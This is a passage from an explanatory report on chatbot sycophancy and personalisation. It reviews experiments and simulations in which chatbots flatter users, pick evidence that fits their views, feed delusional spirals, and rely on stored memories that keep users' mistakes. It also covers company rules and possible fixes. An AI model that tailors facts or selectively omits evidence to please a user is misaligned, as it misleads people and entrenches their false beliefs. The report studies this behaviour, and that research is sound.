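The headline figures in the Princeton audit and *AI Pandering* are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.1-point shift is the average change in an answer's slant, while the 60% to 90% rate is how often a chatbot ended up on the user's side, however far it moved. If a chatbot starts out neutral and ends up mildly sympathetic in nearly every conversation, the rate will be high and the average shift small.

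DeepSeek's characters also expressed a consistent ideology in message after message. A real person's account may contain recipes, spreadsheets and perhaps a single complaint about petrol prices, and many people hold a mixture of left-wing and right-wing opinions. Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that their characters made ideology easier to infer than most real users do, and they treat their estimates as an upper limit for ordinary use.

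Where the information appeared probably mattered as well. Bisbee and colleagues put the user's opinions in the current conversation, where the chatbot had to respond to them. The Princeton researchers asked fairly neutral questions, so the chatbot could get any opinions only from its memory of the user. A single sentence of stated opinion was enough to make models less accurate on exam questions, so it is not surprising that a whole argument had a large effect.

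In *AI Pandering*, the chatbot's messages became only slightly more similar to the user's as the conversation went on. Each further message raised similarity by 0.0016 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.65 and 0.80, so ten more messages would add less than 0.02. Conversation length therefore explains little of the accommodation, most of which must have come early, when the character first stated its case. These conversations differ from the Princeton questions mainly in that the user was arguing.

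The models' ages may also explain some of the gap. GPT-4o dates from 2024, whereas the audit tested ChatGPT as people were using it in November 2026. Newer models may be less easily swayed by their users, but no one has run both tests on the same model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Bisbee and colleagues analysed 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with older ChatGPT models. They compiled 60 pairs of terms that Americans on the right and left use for the same thing, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", and scored each side of a conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). For every one-point rise in the user's score, ChatGPT's score rose by 0.32. The relationship held when the researchers compared conversations on the same topic, and was stronger, at 0.42, across different conversations by the same user.

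So chatbots do adapt somewhat to real people, even without a long argument. But borrowing someone's vocabulary is a weak form of agreement. If a user asks what the death tax is, a helpful reply will probably contain the words "death tax", and it may still give the same figures an economist would. WildChat also attracted people who wanted to experiment with chatbots, and the researchers found only three users who called themselves conservative.

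The field evidence suggests that memory alone is unlikely to give most ChatGPT users answers about politics tailored to their party. The persona evidence shows that a chatbot can become much more accommodating when a committed partisan argues with it, mostly in what it says about values and how strongly it states facts. How much tailoring the public gets therefore depends partly on how many people argue with chatbots, which neither study measured.

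A better test would use real people and questions that have a correct answer. Social Science Prediction Platform's *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization* describes such an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Participants first discussed Trump's economic and trade policies with an AI interviewer, then earned money for correctly predicting whether his approval ratings on those subjects would rise or fall. Some could consult an assistant that had access to their interview, others could consult one that didn't, and the rest had no AI. Because the ratings later show who was right, researchers can tell whether an assistant merely adopts its user's emphasis or also makes its user's mistakes.

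## What tailored answers do to people's beliefs and choices

A tailored answer changes public opinion only if people believe it, and testing that requires real people. In one of the broadest such experiments, a chatbot that mostly argued for whatever its users already favoured still brought their decisions closer together. But other experiments and simulations seem to show that an agreeable chatbot leaves people surer of their mistakes.

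### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten decisions, chosen at random from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving little or giving a substantial amount.

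Participants made about a third of their decisions without help. Before another third, they talked for around three minutes to an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Before the rest, they talked to the same chatbot with an extra instruction to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each conversation began with a message stating which way the participant was leaning, and participants could edit this message before sending it.

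A language model then checked each conversation against a list of arguments for and against each choice. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The table shows how the gap between the average decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions changed. The unit is the standard deviation (SD) of decisions made without a chatbot.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
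|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between opposite-leaning users | 1.03 SD | 0.81 SD | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22 SD, or about a fifth, which is close to what the Financial Times assumed for an untailored answer. Extra sycophancy removed roughly 85% of that reduction. The resulting gap of 1.00 SD is statistically indistinguishable from the gap without a chatbot, so the extra sycophancy did not push people further apart.

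The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and 10 of those results were significant by a lenient test. Only one task, a question about how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed significant divergence by the same test. With 30 tasks, chance alone could easily produce one such result.

On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 SD and made them more confident. On the other 23 tasks, the ordinary chatbot raised participants' confidence that they had made the best decision by 0.13 SD. The more sycophantic chatbot raised it by 0.20 SD, although it changed their decisions less.

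Few experts expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the result, assuming the chatbot was sycophantic. Of these, 82.3% predicted divergence, and only 10.0% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that explaining sycophancy first may have encouraged pessimistic predictions.

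About a tenth of the experts expected flattery to backfire, perhaps because people would see through it and reconsider. If this explained the convergence, more flattery should have led to more convergence, but it led to less. The content of the conversation also mattered more than its tone. The share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how little people converged, and the chatbot's use of praise was the worst.

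### Whether agreement makes people listen

Tailoring might still help if it made people more willing to accept the rest of an answer. In *Bytes of a Feather* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that had been assigned an opinion at random. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their view. Whether it shared their personality made little or no difference.

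People can call a chatbot persuasive without changing their minds. Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether opposing arguments and objective facts had more effect when the chatbot also gave more supporting arguments, and found no sign that they did. The check relied on natural variation between conversations rather than a separate experiment, but it counts against the idea that a less accurate answer makes up for its errors by being easier to accept.

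Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This is compatible with the result of Eder and colleagues, who compared agreement with open disagreement. People may like a chatbot that mostly agrees with them but gain nothing more from one that always does.

That gives some support to Williams's view that the market won't reward ever more pandering. So do Conlon and Schwardmann's tests of 102 other models with the same opening messages. All of the models favoured the user's leaning, but about three quarters did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and this tendency has shown no upward trend since 2024. But a short chat about a small cash prize is a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot they confide in every day.

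### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people's beliefs converge because they expect a chatbot to flatter them and they adjust for it. In an illustration of their mathematical model, Ana estimates the job losses from a higher minimum wage at 0% and Ben estimates them at 4%.

The chatbot in the model has its own estimate, *s*, which contains some error. Its objective penalises misreporting this estimate but rewards pleasing the user, so it shifts its answer by a fixed amount, β, in the direction the user leans. If *s* is 2% and β is 1 point, Ana hears 1% and Ben hears 3%.

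Users don't know β exactly, but they know how large it is on average. If Ana and Ben both expect a shift of 1 point, Ana adds a point to what she hears, Ben subtracts one, and both arrive at 2%. They then combine this corrected figure with their original view. If they give it a weight of one half, Ana ends up at 1% and Ben at 3%. The gap between them falls from 4 points to 2, exactly as it would have done without flattery. In general:

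change in gap = *w* × [2 × (β − expected β) − original gap]

Here *w* is the weight on the corrected answer. If the chatbot is more sycophantic than users expect, they converge less. With a β of 2, Ana hears 0% and Ben hears 4%. They still correct by only 1 point, treat the answers as 1% and 3%, and end up at 0.5% and 3.5%, a gap of 3 points. The same happens if β is 1 and neither expects any flattery. They move apart only if β exceeds what they expect by more than half the original gap, which here means more than 2 points.

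The model fits the main results. Participants presumably knew roughly how ordinary chatbots behave, so they could correct for the ordinary version but not for the one with the extra instruction. The model also predicts that people unfamiliar with chatbots will converge less, and participants who used AI less than once a week did converge less.

But the experiment doesn't show that people were discounting flattery. Their views would also converge if they took every answer at face value, as long as the answers were less extreme than their own views. A chatbot that gives 62 arguments in 100 for the user's side still gives 38 against it, and some of those may be new to the user. The difference between frequent and infrequent users is better evidence for discounting, but frequent users may be more skilled at getting useful information from a chatbot.

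Even in the model, flattery reduces convergence if it varies. A user who is right about the average β can't tell how much flattery a particular answer contains, so a careful user gives the answer less weight. Suppose the user's own uncertainty and the chatbot's error have equal variances. The answer gets a weight of one half if flattery is constant, but only one third if flattery varies by the same amount again.

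Long-term memory could make it much harder for users to discount flattery. None of the three conditions gave the chatbot a memory or a user profile. Participants had just told it which way they were leaning, so they knew which way it might slant its answer to flatter them. Someone who asks a neutral question after forgetting a remark made months ago has no such warning. If the chatbot drew on a stored record of Ana's old opinion and answered 1%, she might reasonably take that for the economists' figure. Users who expect flattery may also make the opposite mistake and "correct" an honest answer.

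In real ChatGPT accounts, memory slanted answers slightly on average, which limits the harm the slant could do to most people. But no result from the 30 tasks shows whether users notice the slant or correct for it.

### Surer, but no closer to the truth

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested what happens when a chatbot chooses evidence to suit its user's guess. They gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle, in which participants try to work out the hidden rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two".

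Participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds of guesses in total. The groups differed in how the chatbot picked its sequences.

| How the chatbot picked sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
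| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to pick | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot, in the last row, found the rule about as rarely as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. A fifth group had a chatbot that praised them enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule. So here too, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the flattery.

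Random sequences made people much less confident, but most of them still didn't find the rule. They learned mainly that their guess was wrong, which is useful to know. The ordinary chatbot's examples were valid but didn't reveal this. If someone believes the rule is "goes up by two", then 8, 10, 12 fits their guess and can't show them that the guess is wrong.

The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot. People who attempt the original puzzle alone also tend to test sequences that fit their guess, so the ordinary chatbot may not have made participants any worse at it. The results show, however, that the chatbot was a much poorer source of evidence than a random list.

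Batista and Griffiths also prove that tailored examples can polarise a group of users without changing its average belief. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 70% chance that some claim is true. Each voices a belief in line with those odds, so about 70 say it is true and 30 say it is false. The chatbot gives each person examples that fit what they said, and they treat the examples as a fair sample. After enough conversation, about 70 will be nearly certain that the claim is true and about 30 nearly certain that it is false, so the average belief is still 70%.

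### How a belief can spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulate long conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, a user who revises every belief exactly as the laws of probability require. They do this to test whether sycophancy can mislead people who make no errors of reasoning.

Suppose Dana is undecided about whether a vaccine is dangerous. In fact it is safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

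1. Dana voices an opinion. The more strongly she believes the vaccine is dangerous, the more likely she is to say so.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming, as a report of a rare allergic reaction would be.
3. The chatbot mentions one of the facts. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks a fact that supports what Dana has just said, if it has one.
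4. Dana, who assumes the choice was random, updates her belief and voices an opinion again.

With these settings, one alarming fact raises Dana's belief that the vaccine is dangerous from 50% to 60%. A second takes it to 69% and a third to 77%. She becomes 99% certain once she has heard 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones.

A sycophantic chatbot can cause this without lying. When Dana says the vaccine is dangerous, the chatbot mentions an alarming fact if at least one of the two facts is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. When she says it is safe, she hears an alarming fact only if both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. While she is undecided, she voices each view equally often, so 40% of what she hears is alarming, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is 77% confident that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so more often, and 53% of what she hears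 is alarming. From then on, the conversation tends to strengthen her false belief, even though most of the available facts are reassuring.

The first few facts could just as easily have been reassuring, and then the same chatbot would have pushed Dana towards the truth. Sycophancy therefore drives initially undecided people towards opposite extremes, and which of them end up deluded depends on chance. Where many people already lean towards the same falsehood, more of the spirals would end in that falsehood, and the errors would not cancel out.

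Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent facts and was sycophantic in every reply, half the users became at least 99% certain of a false claim. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, users reached that level of certainty significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced this risk but did not eliminate it.

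They then simulated a user who knows that chatbots may flatter and tries to estimate how much this one does. Such users went wrong far less often. They did best against extreme sycophancy, which was easy to detect, but remained vulnerable to chatbots that flattered in 10% to 50% of their replies. These users also found it harder to catch a chatbot that only selected true facts than one that made things up. Real people may also remain vulnerable even when they suspect flattery. Chat transcripts show that two men with well-publicised delusions, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but carried on regardless.

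In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, rational users also expect flattery but end up closer together. The apparent contradiction arises partly because flattery works differently in the model and the simulations. In the model, it adds a certain amount to a number, and a user who knows the amount can subtract it. In the simulations, it hides facts, and Dana can't restore a fact she never heard. The model also predicts the average effect, while the simulations count rare disasters. On average, the simulated users who knew about flattery moved towards the truth unless the chatbot flattered them most of the time.

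Dana is also unusually vulnerable because she starts out undecided, hears about vaccines only from the chatbot and talks to it for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues report that spirals become rarer when the user starts out more confident in the truth. Real people also have doctors, newspapers and friends who disagree with them, which should help unless they come to trust the chatbot more than those sources.

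### Political facts and political opinions

Two larger experiments tested ordinary chatbots on politics, one with factual claims and the other with policy proposals. Both had a standard of comparison independent of the chatbot, though neither directly measured agreement with experts.

Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared chatbots with web search in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They first surveyed 2,499 British adults after the July 2024 general election, and estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote.

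In the experiment that followed, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four subjects, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones. The changes were small, less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, and about the same for both methods.

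The title's "as effectively" is a little too strong. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore differences smaller than 0.05, but the range extends beyond that in both directions, so either method could still have a small advantage.

A second experiment, with 1,711 people, tested tailoring more directly. Some participants used GPT-4o with instructions to support their existing beliefs, and others used the standard version. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in what the two groups came to believe. The models date from 2024, but the result fits the evidence that chatbots adapt to users' views less on facts than on opinions. The groups may also have ended up alike because participants were checking whether particular claims were true, rather than looking for support for a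 view.

Policy questions usually have no list of true answers, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard instead. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions competing experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Pollsters record the participants' opinions before and after. The study took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots themselves, and tested whether talking to a chatbot changed opinions in the same direction as deliberation had.

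Researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each of them one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed a set of proposals with the chatbot, and the rest talked to it about travel. Among those who discussed the proposals, support for each one tended to move in the same direction as it had in earlier deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so discussing the proposals must have caused it. The six models had very similar effects.

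That is encouraging for Williams, since citizens who have questioned experts are a reasonable stand-in for an informed public. But the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. In the original polls, deliberation reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After the chats, the standard deviation had risen by about 0.1 points and the party gap had hardly changed.

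Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason, because a chatbot may challenge people less than a room of fellow citizens does. They didn't test this, and the rise in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Even so, public opinion moved in the direction an informed public might take, while individuals stayed as far apart as before. We would expect this pattern if chatbots gave everyone the same information and also tailored their answers.

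Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) report clearer divergence on Reddit, a large discussion site, in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They analysed millions of comments from its biggest political forum. After the release of ChatGPT, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical author on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments probably written with AI tended to echo the post they were answering. That post often came from the writer's own side, so the echo usually reinforced what the writer already thought. Comments on the forum also became less hostile.

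This evidence is about what people post, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a reply may publish a stronger opinion than they hold. The study also had to guess which comments involved AI from features such as their length and how predictable their wording was. Still, it suggests that tailored text could reach people who never asked for it, through comments that other readers will take for ordinary human opinion.

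### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared a chatbot with. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice, the British study with a search engine, and Batista and Griffiths with random evidence. A chatbot can easily be better than nothing and worse than an unbiased source. Comparisons with no advice or a search engine test Williams's claim that chatbots improve on what people would otherwise have, while the comparison with random evidence comes closer to measuring the harm tailoring does.

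The same problem affects a study of personal quarrels by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. Participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair a conflict, and more convinced that they were in the right, than those whose chatbot was told not to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study doesn't show how either group compares with people who had no chatbot, so the sycophantic version may have hardened people's attitudes or the other version may have softened them.

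Results also depend on whether the chatbot behaved normally. Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied four highly polarised political issues, and Batista and Griffiths cite them as finding that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in that study, and only models explicitly told to be sycophantic, or the reverse, sometimes shifted them. This fits the results from the 30 tasks, where an ordinary chatbot also did not move people's views further apart and extra sycophancy pushed in that direction.

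The remaining difference, between convergence and no effect, may reflect how firmly people held their views. Few people have a settled opinion about how many counting jobs to do for 25 cents each, so a few new arguments can change their decision. Political convictions are harder to change in either direction. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that claimed to belong to one of the two main parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. Their positions on the issue did not shift measurably, whichever chatbot they got.

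Participants' feelings about the parties did change. They felt warmer towards the other party when an opponent agreed with them, and cooler towards their own when a fellow member disagreed. Nearly all of these effects had disappeared a month later. Kim and colleagues were unusual in checking whether the effects lasted, and their result is a reason for caution about any experiment, reassuring or alarming, that measures beliefs only a few minutes after a chat.

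Researchers also define "moving apart" differently. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the averages of two groups, while *DeliberationBench* measured the spread of all opinions, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose two groups are the same size, with everyone in the first starting at 30 and everyone in the second at 70. After talking to a chatbot, the first group is split evenly between 20 and 50, and the second between 50 and 80. The gap between the group averages has shrunk from 40 points to 30, but the standard deviation of all opinions has risen from 20 to about 21.

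Finally, short experiments can't rule out the spirals seen in the simulations. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. If one user in a thousand were vulnerable, an experiment with 1,500 participants would probably include only one or two of them, and their three-minute conversations would end long before the hundredth round.

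## How to adapt an answer to the user without changing its substance

A chatbot that has no information about its user can't repeat the user's mistakes, but it also can't warn someone with diabetes about a sugary cough syrup or explain inflation to a ten-year-old in words she knows. Most people would want it to give that warning and that explanation, so the practical problem is to let some facts about the user affect the answer and not others.

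### What may vary with the user

In principle, a chatbot can adapt its language, reading level, length, tone and examples to the user without making an answer less accurate, although training models to be warmer did make them less accurate. It can also adapt advice that depends on the user's own circumstances. But every user should get the same account of what is true, how sure the experts are and what the main positions are.

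A pharmacist adapts her advice in roughly this way. She asks about blood pressure before recommending a cold remedy, because the right remedy depends on it, but she doesn't ask how the customer votes. She uses the customer's opinion of the remedies only to decide what to explain.

The user's circumstances can change *e*, the expert position in the formula for a chatbot's answer, because experts would give different advice to people in different circumstances. The user's beliefs shouldn't change the answer's substance, so λ, the degree of tailoring, should stay at zero.

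Suppose two people ask a chatbot what to take for a cold and a blocked nose. Cara believes antibiotics cure colds and has no other health problems. Farid is a retired nurse with high blood pressure. The answer to Cara might suggest decongestant tablets and explain in plain words why antibiotics won't help. The answer to Farid might use medical terms, warn him that decongestants can raise blood pressure, and suggest a salt-water spray instead.

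The two recommendations differ only because the users' health differs. If Cara developed high blood pressure, she should get Farid's warning whatever she thought of it. Farid doesn't need the explanation about antibiotics, since he isn't planning to take any. Leaving it out of Cara's answer would be a failure even if the rest were true, because she might then ask her doctor for antibiotics. Telling her that they "help some people with colds" would be worse.

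The minimum wage is a harder case. Suppose it rises by $1 an hour. Ben owns a café and expects the rise to eliminate 4% of low-paid jobs. Ana waits tables in another café and expects it to eliminate none. If Ben has six minimum-wage staff who each work 30 hours a week, his wage bill goes up by $9,360 a year before taxes. If Ana works the same hours, she earns $1,560 more a year, provided she keeps her job and her hours. A good answer can give each of them the figure that applies to them. It should also give both of them economists' best estimate, a loss of 2% of low-paid jobs, and the same indication of how much economists disagree.

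The answer can also weigh lost jobs against higher pay according to each person's values, as long as the estimate stays the same.

Ben's café is both a relevant fact and a clue to his opinion. The chatbot needs it to do his sum, but using it may shift the estimate of job losses towards what café owners tend to believe. Even if the estimate stays at 2%, an answer with five paragraphs on wage bills and one line on workers' pay would give him a lopsided picture. One solution is to give everybody the same short account of the evidence, followed by a clearly marked personal part. That makes answers longer and sometimes duller, but Ben can see which part depends on information about him.

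### How much to leave to the user

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) object to giving everyone the same model, because developers usually train its behaviour on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who can't represent hundreds of millions of users. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Personalisation could reduce it, and could also help people who write in dialects or have disabilities that affect communication. The risks they list are lost privacy, dependence, profiling, reinforced biases and political polarisation.

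The proposed system has three tiers of control. The law forbids some things, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, so one might allow a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist ones. Users control whatever remains, such as reading level and style, but they can't permit anything a higher tier forbids.

This scheme works well for extreme content and for style, but it does little to prevent a slight slant in an estimate of job losses. No law forbids such a slant, so each company decides whether to allow it. Kirk and colleagues leave political substance to each company's discretion, so nothing guarantees that users of different products will get the same facts.

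The case for fitting answers to individual values is strongest where no expert answer exists. Kirk and colleagues give the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that gave priority to Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A user in Lagos or Jakarta had good reason to want a different answer. Similarly, a Catholic thinking about euthanasia may get more help from an answer that starts from Catholic commitments than from one that starts from a developer's.

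This approach removes some of the challenge people get from hearing views they don't share. It also requires accurate information about the user's values. A chatbot that infers them from a label may get them wrong, as when two models shifted their answers to the right for a self-described conservative who had argued for a left-wing policy. Kirk and colleagues accept that such inferences may not serve users' interests as users would see them on reflection. Asking users what they value avoids some of the guesswork but takes them more effort.

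The case for one shared account of the facts is that people can't argue usefully about a policy if they have read different figures. Matthews's hope that chatbots will pull people together depends on such an account. But if the experts are wrong, everyone gets the same error. Somebody also has to choose which facts to include, and that choice depends partly on values.

A chatbot can largely give all users the same facts while adapting its answers to their individual values, as in the answers to Ana and Ben. This seems the best default because users give up very little and can still reach different conclusions. Hardly anyone wants an incorrect figure, even one that supports their view.

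### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new part, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. This is a sensible use of memory, because what a model remembers about Ben is good evidence of what he wants, though not of how many jobs will be lost.

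OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely.

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) states that, on objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance merely to agree. On subjects with several perspectives, it should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. In one example of a proper use of memory, a user asks who plays for "the Giants", a name shared by several teams. If memory records that the user supports the San Francisco Giants, the model can give that team's players. Otherwise, it should ask which team the user means or cover them all.

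Under the 2025 rules, users could override the requirements on objectivity and sycophancy only by asking explicitly. For example, a user could ask for the libertarian case against the minimum wage and get it, but a history of libertarian remarks was not enough.

The rule on expressing uncertainty was weaker, a "guideline" that a model could set aside because of contextual cues or the user's history. A chatbot that had learned that Ben disliked hedging might have given him a more confident estimate than it gave Ana. A separate rule limited this by requiring models to be honest about their confidence. Still, the experts' level of certainty is part of an answer's substance, and a user's preference for blunt prose shouldn't change it.

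Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with an older one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Ben's café is a difficult case because the model should use a fact for one part of the answer and ignore it for another.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant, who has to serve people of every political persuasion. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and keep its own opinions to itself. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who won't like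 it. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence.

Both companies' rules therefore come close to distinguishing form from substance. However, the rules describe how each company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What the companies' own tests leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias. OpenAI's, from October 2025, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Anthropic's, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests to defend each party's health policy, and compares the quality of the two replies. Neither test gives the model a user's stored memories. The tests can show whether a model treats left-wing and right-wing requests alike, but not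 whether it answers the same neutral question differently when its memory suggests that the user is a Republican.

OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the document. A version of GPT-5 grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median grade of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

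Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise. The conversations average fewer than three per point and mostly involve simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe describe no comparison between users with different memories. The test also grades each reply separately, which makes tailoring hard to detect. A reply that calls the job losses "small" and one that calls them "significant" might both pass, and someone would have to notice that the first always went to Ana and the second to Ben to see the problem.

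### Asking the model to check first

A simple remedy is to have the model reason about whether a question really requires the user's profile and memories before answering it. Wang and colleagues tried this with five of the models in their PRISK test, which measures how profiles and memories change answers. The table shows each model's scores without and with this step. The number in brackets is its score when it had no personal information. Higher scores are better.

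| Model | Resistance to irrelevant personalisation | Useful options included | Resistance to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 96.5 → 100.0 (100) | 39.1 → 45.4 (86.5) | 20.3 → 48.0 (99.5) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 (100) | 30.6 → 38.9 (83.0) | 0.4 → 42.5 (52.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 → 96.5 (100) | 36.6 → 42.1 (84.1) | 24.1 → 56.0 (99.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 → 85.5 (100) | 46.9 → 53.1 (77.8) | 14.9 → 34.0 (99.8) |
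| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 (99.4) | 22.1 → 36.3 (71.3) | 0.4 → 21.0 (55.1) |

Checking first removed most of the irrelevant personal references, and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the most. But the models recovered only 12% to 29% of what they had lost on useful options. On sycophancy, four of the five models recovered between about a fifth and two fifths of their loss. Haiku recovered about four fifths, partly because its score with no personal information was only 52.1, so it had less to recover.

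Wang and colleagues conclude that personal information changes the answer more deeply than by adding explicit references to the user. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Asking the model whether a profile is necessary works when the answer is no, as when someone wants to know what gross domestic product is. But when someone asks for ways to earn extra money, their age and health are relevant, so the model will keep using them and may still leave out options that would have suited the person. For such questions, it might be better to tell the model to list the options first and look at the profile afterwards, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

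A model can rely less on the profile without seeming much less helpful. In the study, human raters scored the usefulness of answers, and large changes in the models' behaviour did not always lead to equally large changes in usefulness.

### Repairing what the memory stores

Other remedies change the memory itself. In the MIST experiments, the storage system Mem0 tended to keep a user's mistaken belief and drop the correction. Bensal and colleagues tried three repairs:

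1. They added a warning that stored memories might be opinions or misconceptions, and told the model to answer as a neutral observer.
2. They relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would store the corrections too.
3. They replaced Mem0's notes with prose summaries of what both sides had said, at roughly the same length as ordinary memory notes.

They also used 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations to check whether each repair made the memory less useful. The table gives percentages. Sycophancy again means switching from a correct answer to the one that fits the user's mistake.

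| Memory | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science questions | Accuracy, science questions | Accuracy, recall questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, unchanged | 41.0 | 4.3 | 84.9 | 73.6 |
| Warning added | 26.5 | 2.4 | 86.5 | 72.6 |
| Assistant's messages stored | 20.3 | 2.2 | 87.1 | 75.2 |
| Summaries | 12.8 | 1.3 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

Summaries worked best on every measure. On science questions, they reduced sycophancy to about the level GPT-5.2 showed when given the whole conversation. The warning also reduced sycophancy, but it slightly lowered recall accuracy, perhaps because it led the model to discount correct memories.

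None of the repairs is ready for a commercial product. Relabelling the messages makes Mem0 attribute the correction to the user, so Cara's note might record that she believes both that antibiotics cure colds and that they don't. Bensal and colleagues use relabelling only to show that storing corrections helps, and they suggest keeping both statements, each attributed to the right speaker. Their summaries have no way to replace old information with new, so contradictions would accumulate over months of use. They also tested the repairs only on Mem0, the system most consistently prone to the problem, and the repairs may help other systems less.

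### Deciding when to use memory

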